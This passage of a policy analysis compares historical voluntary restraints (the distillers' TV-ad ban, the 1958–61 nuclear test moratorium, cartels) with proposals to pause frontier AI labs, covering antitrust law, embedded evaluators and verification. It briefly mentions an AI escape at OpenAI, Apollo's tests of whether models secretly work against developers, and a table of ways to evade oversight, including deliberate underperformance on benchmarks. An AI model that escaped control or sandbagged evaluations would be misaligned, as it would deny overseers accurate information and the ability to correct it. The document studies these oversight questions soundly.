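- In March 1996 it ran a commercial on a cable sports channel during a little-watched equestrian event. Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Bucks Voluntary Ban on TV Advertising With Spot on Cable* (1996) quoted a critic who called this a way to "test the water".
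- In June it ran the same commercial on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas, and received about 100 calls expressing mixed opinions.
- It then bought late-evening slots on a station in New Hampshire that reached the Boston area.
- In October it began advertising gin on the radio, according to Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads*.

The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that Allied Domecq had already been advertising a brandy for five years when Seagram ran its commercial. Seagram's was the first such commercial by a major US liquor company on an English-language station, but the trade body had evidently tolerated some earlier breaches.

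Politicians objected too late and had too little power to stop the commercials. On 13 June Representative Joseph Kennedy II proposed a law to ban them. In October the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission called them "a troubling new development", but his agency licensed broadcasters and didn't regulate advertising. On 7 November the Distilled Spirits Council, the trade body, dropped its voluntary ban for everyone (Minnesota Daily's *Liquor industry ends era responsible ads*). A Supreme Court decision partly prompted the change, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. That was presumably the May ruling that struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising alcohol prices, which made a legal ban on liquor commercials look less likely to survive in court.

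The trade body's review board could only urge a company to change or withdraw an advertisement, with no real punishment for refusing. In its *Semi Annual Code Report* for late 2005, the council still reported "100% compliance" by members with the board's decisions over the decades. Compliance can stay at 100% if the industry drops a rule once a large member refuses to follow it.

Liquor makers' agreement not to advertise on television lasted 48 years, then collapsed within eight months of Seagram's first commercial. Rivals could see the breach at once, but they had little reason to punish it because they too were losing sales to beer and wine.

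### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and fear of the fallout grew around the world. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two did the same. All three then hurried to finish tests before the deadline (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The US and Britain stopped on 31 October, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in November.

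The formal promises soon weakened. The US and Britain extended their one-year halt to nuclear weapons tests by two months, to the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union said it wouldn't resume until another country did. On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower declared the US free to resume testing, though it would give notice first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). Even so, the US held no weapons tests for another 20 months. Both sides evidently had reasons to hold back besides their promises, including the wish not to be blamed for starting again.

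The US and the Soviet Union never agreed on inspection. In 1958 scientists from both sides had concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. New American data then wrongly suggested that small tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. In the early 1960s the US usually asked for 20 visits a year by inspectors to suspicious sites, while the Soviet Union would accept about three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country's position was. A lab that is behind its rivals might resist an embedded evaluator for the same reason.

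The two sides hadn't settled what counted as a test either. In 1959 scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, found that an accident might set off some of the bombs already in service. They proposed experiments with so little nuclear material that there would be almost no nuclear explosion. Eisenhower secretly approved these on the understanding that they weren't weapons tests under the moratorium. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) counts 35 at Los Alamos, the largest of which released less energy than half a pound of explosive.

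These experiments were probably within the spirit of the moratorium, and they led to a safer design for at least one weapon. But if the Soviet Union had detected them, it could easily have called them cheating. They also show a disadvantage of pausing, since some safety problems had to wait until full testing resumed. Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble without tests, although a weapons laboratory has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

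By the summer of 1961, trust was running out. The Spectator's *Test Case* (1961) complained that American officials were leaking suspicions that the Soviet Union had been testing secretly all along, but they had no proof. France had never joined the moratorium and had begun testing in 1960. In May 1961, the Soviet Union threatened to resume testing if France continued. The United States and the Soviet Union were also in a crisis over Berlin.

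On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. President Kennedy said in The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) that it had prepared secretly for many months, then set off more than 40 explosions in about two months. The US responded with an underground test in mid-September, but wasn't ready for a new series of atmospheric tests until late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test.

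The Soviet Union gained this head start through preparations alone, without a secret explosion. Monitoring posts were there to detect tests, so they could have worked perfectly and still missed the preparations. Similarly, a lab could stop training but keep buying chips, collecting data and writing code, and be ready to start a huge run the day a pause ended. An inspector who checked only whether training had stopped would miss this.

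Kennedy also said that a country couldn't keep its best scientists on standby for tests that might never happen. Much of the testing staff at Los Alamos had moved to other work within a year, which supports his point. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down first is less risky for a side that can restart quickly. The United States, which took the moratorium more seriously, had lost some of that ability.

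Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963 avoided the need for inspection by banning only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance. The three countries kept to the treaty, but underground tests, which it still allowed, became routine. A limit that rivals can check may last much longer than one they can't, but they will probably compete harder in whatever it doesn't cover.

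### Evidence from larger groups of firms

Individual cases can't show how often voluntary restraint fails. Two lines of research, one on an industry safety code and one on cartels (groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high), cover many more firms.

American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Members of the industry's trade association had to follow more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none by the end of the 1990s.

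King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same sector. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. That gap was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for lasting differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that membership didn't help than that it did harm.

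That second analysis is limited because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by using facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again found that membership did not reduce pollution. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, was 7–9% higher than that of comparable plants, which would cancel out more than a year of the industry's average improvement.

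Responsible Care may still have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that it reduced the spillovers from participating companies to the rest of the industry. That would give companies a reason to keep the code even if it didn't make their plants cleaner. AI labs' safety frameworks could work similarly.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where the researcher Joseph Rees judged self-regulation highly successful. The nuclear industry's own inspectors could pass their findings to the government regulator. They did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that chemical companies had later added outside verification too, at least for a new security programme.

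Cartels are a useful comparison because each member can gain by cheating, and no court will enforce an illegal agreement. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviews studies of cartels and finds that they lasted about five years on average, though many broke up very early and others survived for more than a decade. Cheating ended some, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems.

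*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) examined modern international cartels and separated those that authorities broke up from those that fell apart on their own. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fall apart. Retaliation may partly be a sign that a cartel is already in trouble, and researchers mostly know about cartels that authorities caught. Still, the finding is another reason to doubt that labs could sustain a pause by threatening to race forever after one breach.

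### Comparing the seven cases

The table sets these three collapses beside the four agreements that held, at least in part.

| Agreement | Rivals | Could others see a breach? | Penalty | Outside authority | Clear limit? | Competition from outside the agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine pledge, 2020 | 9 companies | Yes, through trial data | The regulator could refuse approval | US drug regulator | Only after the regulator set details | Little in the US | Kept |
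| DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Many laboratories in a small field | Mostly, once someone published | Lost reputation, later lost grants | Research funder, from 1975 | Fairly | Little | Held for seven months until official rules replaced it |
| DuPont's CFC promise, 1975–88 | One company among several producers | No, DuPont judged the evidence itself | None | Treaty, from 1987 | No | Strong until the treaty | Honoured after nearly 13 years |
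| Japan's horsepower cap, 1989–2004 | Japan's car makers | Only in the stated figures | No formal one | Transport ministry, informally | Yes | Some, from foreign cars | Lasted 15 years, mostly on paper |
| US racing ban, 1957–62 | Three large car makers and smaller ones | Open racing yes, secret support hardly | None | None, though Congress might legislate | Partly | Little | Collapsed after five years |
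| Distillers' television ban, 1948–96 | Members of a trade body | Yes, immediately | None | None | Yes | Strong, from beer and wine | Collapsed after 48 years |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | 3 states | Large tests yes, preparations no | Others would resume | None | Mostly, except for tiny tests | Some, from France | Collapsed after 34 months |

Outside authority best separates the agreements that held from those that collapsed. By the end, an official body backed each of the four that held and none of the three that collapsed. A clear limit and visible breaches seem to matter less by themselves, since the distillers had both and their agreement still collapsed. A small number of rivals did not guarantee success either, because the test moratorium had only three members.

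This pattern is weaker than it looks. If four of the seven agreements had an authority behind them by chance, the probability that they would be exactly the four that held is 1 in 35, or about 3%. But the table compares six features, and if each divided the cases four to three, the probability that at least one would match the results perfectly could be as high as 6 in 35, or 17%. The classification is also debatable. Japan's ministry never made the cap a formal rule, and Congress put similar informal pressure on American car makers. If both or neither counted as authorities, the match would no longer be perfect.

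These cases aren't a random sample either, because historians write much more about agreements that became famous or ended dramatically than about those that faded away. "Held" and "collapsed" are also crude labels. The distillers' ban eventually collapsed, but it lasted longer than any of the four agreements that held, and anyone who studied it in 1990 would have called it a success.

An authority may also step in because an agreement is already working. The biologists, for example, had written most of their safeguards before their funder adopted them. The Responsible Care studies compare thousands of plants, so they are better evidence that a code without penalties may change little, but they cover only one industry.

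### How AI labs differ

AI labs have less time to notice and answer a breach. The ban ended about eight months after Seagram aired one obscure commercial. In that time, a lab that released models as often as Anthropic did in the second half of 2026, every 26 days on average, could release about nine. Most would be minor versions, but a rival that waited eight months to respond could fall far behind.

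Breaches by AI labs are also harder to see, because a lab can gain a great deal from a model it never releases. A car maker that secretly backed a team still had to put a car on the track, and a distiller gained nothing from a commercial that nobody watched. In this respect a lab's position is closest to that of the Soviet Union in 1961, which did its most important work before anyone outside could detect it.

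The prizes are larger for AI labs too. Ford wanted to sell more cars, and could lose a season's races and come back the next year. The first lab to build AI that improves itself might never lose its lead. However, lab leaders who fear a catastrophe have a reason for restraint that distillers and car makers lacked.

Foreign rivals put the American labs in a position somewhat like that of the distillers, who watched brewers advertise freely. The US drug regulator could keep Chinese vaccines off the American market while Pfizer waited, but no American agency can stop customers elsewhere from choosing a Chinese model. How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. The best Chinese models trail by roughly four to nine months on the estimates given earlier, so a 60-day pause by all the American labs would probably leave those labs ahead, while a year's pause might not.

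## Could rivals lawfully agree to pause, and could anyone check?

Any American lab can pause on its own, but a binding agreement between labs to pause together might break US antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. Outsiders also couldn't yet reliably check whether labs were keeping to such an agreement. Anthropic has given one group of evaluators wide access since October 2026, and OpenAI has given four groups much narrower access. A law that slowed every frontier lab would remove most of the antitrust problem and could require checks.

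### Why a pause decided alone is safer in law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. It doesn't apply without an agreement, so a lab that decides on its own to stop training faces little legal risk under it. A competitor clause doesn't change this if the lab wrote the clause itself and decides alone when it applies.

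Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning a court condemns them without asking why the companies made them. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

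It isn't always clear whether companies have made an agreement. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. A rival that read this and paused wouldn't have signed anything, and copying a competitor isn't illegal by itself. But regulators can still object to a public offer. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, accused the coupon printer Valassis of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. Anthropic's offer concerns safety, not prices, but its lawyers would probably still worry if its executives began talking to OpenAI's about when to pause.

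Losing an antitrust case could cost more than the pause itself. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount. Suppose a court found that a 60-day joint pause had kept Anthropic's prices 10% higher than they would otherwise have been. On sales of $11.1 billion, the 60-day figure used earlier, customers would have overpaid by about $1 billion, so the damages would be about $3 billion. That is twice what Anthropic would lose if its sales stopped growing for 60 days, and the other labs' customers could sue as well.

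### How coordinated pausing would work

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, the most developed plan of this kind. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to make it safe.
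5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Labs would pause much more often under this scheme than if each responded only to its own tests. Suppose four labs are developing similar models, and each model independently has a 20% chance of failing a round of tests. A lab on its own would pause after 20% of rounds, but under the scheme it would pause after 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). The real figure would probably be lower, because similar models tend to fail together. The scheme is meant to produce these extra pauses, but a customer could complain in court that one lab's bad result had delayed another lab's product.

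Alaga and Schuett describe several versions. The table gives Felstead's view of the legal exposure of each, including a pause required by statute.

| Version | How it works | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each lab contracts separately with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | More defensible than a direct agreement, but still similar to a joint restraint |
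| Formal agreement | The labs promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Legal requirement | A statute makes labs stop at set thresholds | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Using a shared auditor might reduce the legal risk less than it seems to. American courts can treat separate contracts with one middleman as a single agreement if each company signed on the understanding that the others would too. Labs in an assurance game would sign on that understanding, because each wants to pause only if the others do.

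Felstead mainly worries that the features that would make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Labs need firm commitments, prompt notice of failures, a way to check on one another and consequences for cheating. A lawyer trying to reduce the legal risk would want to weaken all of these, leaving a pause that no lab could safely rely on.

### Would a court accept safety as a reason?

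The precedents aren't encouraging. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics stopped members from competing for jobs on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good when it passed the act, so an industry couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

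American broadcasters lost a similar case, brought by the Justice Department, over their code limiting television commercials. One rule generally barred a commercial shorter than a minute from promoting more than one product. In 1982 a federal judge held that this rule was illegal per se because it pushed advertisers to buy more airtime than they wanted. The judge left the limits on total advertising time for a trial, but the broadcasters' association settled and then scrapped the whole code. That included its ban on liquor commercials, which the government hadn't challenged. Labs that put a pause, common tests and incident reports into one agreement could lose all three in a dispute over the pause.

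Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to frontier labs, because an AI catastrophe could harm huge numbers of people who aren't their customers. But bad engineering can kill strangers too, and courts still struck down the engineers' code. The vaccine makers' joint pledge of 2020 looks more helpful, since competitors promised not to seek approval too early. However, it mostly committed them to a standard the regulator would have required anyway, so it restricted them much less than a pause in training would.

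The legal risk is uncertain, but uncertainty alone could stop a cautious company. Even a lab that expected to win might face years of litigation. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

### How governments could make it lawful

Competitors can jointly lobby for a law, even one that would restrict competition, so the labs can ask Congress for a pause that they couldn't arrange themselves without legal risk. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, but in June 2026 thought it was the least likely one in the near term.

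Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests official guidance and new laws modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research. One such law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses for ventures that register. But it protects companies that do research together, whereas a pause would require them to stop. Joint safety tests and incident reports would be easier to protect than a pause because they restrict competition much less.

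Until 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In 2026 they opened a public inquiry about new ones, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI labs. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason. Such guidelines would help labs with federal enforcers, but they wouldn't bind private plaintiffs.

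The White House Accord doesn't solve the problem either, although the president signed it and it encourages the companies to meet about safety standards. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had tacitly approved it. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. But he also wanted companies to set standards together voluntarily while legislators worked on a law, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Limits on speed would be the riskiest of those standards.

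Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bars agreements that limit production or technical development. It makes an exception for agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided the restriction is necessary and leaves real competition. Joint safety research fits this exception better than a pause does. But the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and reduce the dangers, so developers can meet common safety requirements without making an agreement.

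### What embedded evaluators can see

A lawful pause would still need someone to check it. In September, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access.

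| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four outside groups |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, depending on the project |
| Main limits | No customer data or privileged legal material, and usually no details of model architecture | No access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and limits on which staff evaluators can talk to |
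| What they can publish | Findings on risks and incidents, without a company veto | Varies by project |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones, and METR can publicly object | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and use its hardware, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The company generally withholds its models' architecture (their internal design) because evaluators may also work with rivals, but says it tries to share details when the risk assessment requires them. The six can't discuss their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

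This is close to what Amodei promised, but Anthropic's other partners have less access. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", but both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters reporting. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for independence, broad access and protection from retaliation, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

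OpenAI fell further short. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November were for specific projects. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
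- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are useful projects, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of them covers an embedded evaluator's main job, which is to check whether the lab follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's team has four months and Transluce has six weeks. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

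Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, recalled evaluators haggling with the company over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised more, and nobody had a good answer. His account fits the terms OpenAI later published, though he isn't a neutral witness. The company could still expand those terms, since it describes these projects as a first phase.

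### What would show that a lab is pacing?

METR's study of Anthropic suggests what evaluators can learn about how fast a lab is improving its models. The study began before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use.

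thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Someone with access to the unreleased models could see steady acceleration much more clearly. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, and some of its staff were already using them.

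A checker could use several measures, but a lab could get round each of them.

| Measure | What an insider could check | How a lab could still make hidden progress |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip use, power use and the size of each run | Use a partner's chips, split a large run into small ones, or find more efficient methods |
| Internal deployment | Logs of which models staff use, and for what | Label capability research as safety research |
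| Research staff time | Headcount, team assignments and interviews | Give the work to AI agents |
| Benchmark scores | Tests of unreleased models | Leave out a model, or make one perform badly on purpose |

Training compute is probably the easiest to measure, because a large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration. A limit on that growth could therefore have missed the change that worried Amodei. Compute is much better evidence of a full pause in large training runs than of a modest slowdown.

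Staff time is becoming less informative too. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That surely overstates the gain in overall research speed, since METR estimated that progress had only about doubled. Still, a lab could move half its capability researchers to safety and lose little speed if AI agents took over their work.

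Benchmarks are too imprecise for enforcing a moderate speed limit. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic slowed by a fifth, the rate would still be about 1.5 times the old one, which is within that range. The estimate also depends on the method, since including other developers' models gave 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR offered more than one explanation for the difference.

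A waiting period would be easier to check than a slowdown in progress. An evaluator with access to the logs could see whether anyone had used a model for research before a given date. A lab could still argue that the model didn't count as an advance or that the work was for safety, but those disputes are narrower than one over whether progress has slowed by 20%.

The public also has to trust the evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster.

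The argument for secrecy is serious, because publishing how to speed up progress would defeat the purpose of pacing. But secrecy can make a lab's public account sound more certain than its private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI hadn't yet doubled its research speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report added that it seemed "plausible" that the company had passed that point. A government agency with the power to see the unredacted evidence could check such claims without publishing it.

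### Amodei's outline for a law

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The outline he published in November goes further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises its five parts:

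- Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged too dangerous.
- Embedded evaluators would have employee-like access.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

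Because the risk assessment would come before training, a regulator could in principle stop a dangerous run before the model existed. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. According to thezvi, companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a model before it speeds up research on the next one. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety work.

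How much this would slow a lab depends on how useful the previous model is. The table treats the 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 as a normal cycle. It compares a lab that stops all research during the wait with one that uses the previous model to keep working at 80% speed.

| Waiting period | Cycle if research stops | Cycle at 80% speed during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 83 days (17% slower) | 72 days (4% slower) |
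| 60 days | 129 days (47% slower) | 81 days (15% slower) |
| 90 days | 159 days (57% slower) | 86 days (20% slower) |

For example, a lab working at 80% speed during a 60-day wait would do the equivalent of 48 days of normal research. It would then have 21 days of work left, so the next model would take 81 days in total. With a 90-day wait, the lab would finish the next model before it could use the current one for research.

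If research stopped completely, a 60-day wait would cancel nearly all of the doubling that METR found (2 × 69/129 ≈ 1.07). In the more realistic right-hand column, the same wait cancels less than a third of the extra speed. The waiting period therefore probably wouldn't slow the labs much without the safety thresholds.

### Would the law protect the labs that asked for it?

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, made a fuller version of the argument, which Freedom Bunker reproduced. Le Pogam thinks regulating frontier labs would let the companies with the most lawyers write the rules and shut out newcomers. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei doesn't say who would control the officials in charge.

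Some of the rules could have this effect. Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators would take up a larger share of a small lab's budget than of Anthropic's. But the waiting period would hurt the leader most if it covered only models that advance the frontier, because a lab in second place could use a new model immediately. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose that rule. The effect would depend heavily on how Congress defined the frontier.

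A slowdown could also benefit the labs as a group by letting each sell its existing models for longer before a rival made them obsolete, which is partly what a cartel does. The law could reduce this danger by leaving prices alone, having labs send confidential reports to the regulator instead of to each other, and expiring unless Congress renewed it. Felstead also opposes a general antitrust exemption and wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

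Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. They would first define when automated research becomes severely risky, then encourage labs that reach that point to move resources to safer work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Meanwhile, the government would learn more about automated research and support better ways to verify agreements. This approach would do less harm if the danger proved exaggerated, but the preparation could take too long if METR's estimate is right and progress keeps accelerating.

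### Chinese labs and open models

President Trump rejected Amodei's September call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China and keep American dominance. The two objections conflict, but either could prevent an international agreement. Amodei gave China some grounds for suspicion by also calling for tighter controls on advanced chips.

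An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, so the US lead would shrink if those labs kept their current pace. Assuming a six-month lead, a 15% slowdown at American labs would reduce it by about 1.8 months a year, so it would last more than three years. A 47% slowdown would erase it in about 13 months. This suggests the US could adopt the milder form of the waiting period without quickly losing its lead, though perhaps not a long pause. thezvi thinks the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions, and supports the chip controls that Amodei wants. Chinese labs might also slow down somewhat if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

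Open models limit what such a law can do. A government could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but it couldn't recall weights that someone had already downloaded or make every user wait 60 days before doing research with them. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the best models by four to seven months. If a government blocked a dangerous frontier model, anyone could therefore download a similar one a few months later, unless the developers of open models slowed down too. Those months could still help, for instance if defenders used them to fix the security flaws that the blocked model could exploit.

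The law could also be stricter for open models than for closed ones. A company that sells access to a model can add a filter or withdraw the model after finding a problem, but a company that publishes the weights has to get the safeguards right before release. A regulator might reasonably ask for more evidence before weights are published, though this would favour the large closed labs and strengthen the complaint about regulatory capture.

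### Critics who want less, or much more

Some people would regulate the release of models but not research. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI with medicines, which companies can keep developing but must test before selling. Regulating only release would protect customers without slowing useful research. But it wouldn't stop labs from using unreleased models to build stronger ones, as Anthropic was doing, or prevent an escape like the one at OpenAI in July.

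Others think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban would set a clearer goal than a speed limit, but a regulator would still have to decide which models it covered, and inspectors would have to look for secret training. Amodei's evaluators and testing rules could therefore be useful for enforcing a ban too.

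thezvi supports most of the outline but doubts it would be strict enough in practice. A lab could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law without revealing much, and a test achieves little if nobody acts on the result. The power to block models would help, provided the agency had the staff and independence to use it against a popular product.

thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. In January 2026 Amodei said he would prefer a pause if all competitors joined, but by November he was calling a pause "undesirable" as well as infeasible. He may have meant a pause that China didn't join, which would be consistent with his earlier answer. If he meant any pause at all, then better verification and an antitrust exemption wouldn't be enough to get Anthropic to agree to one.
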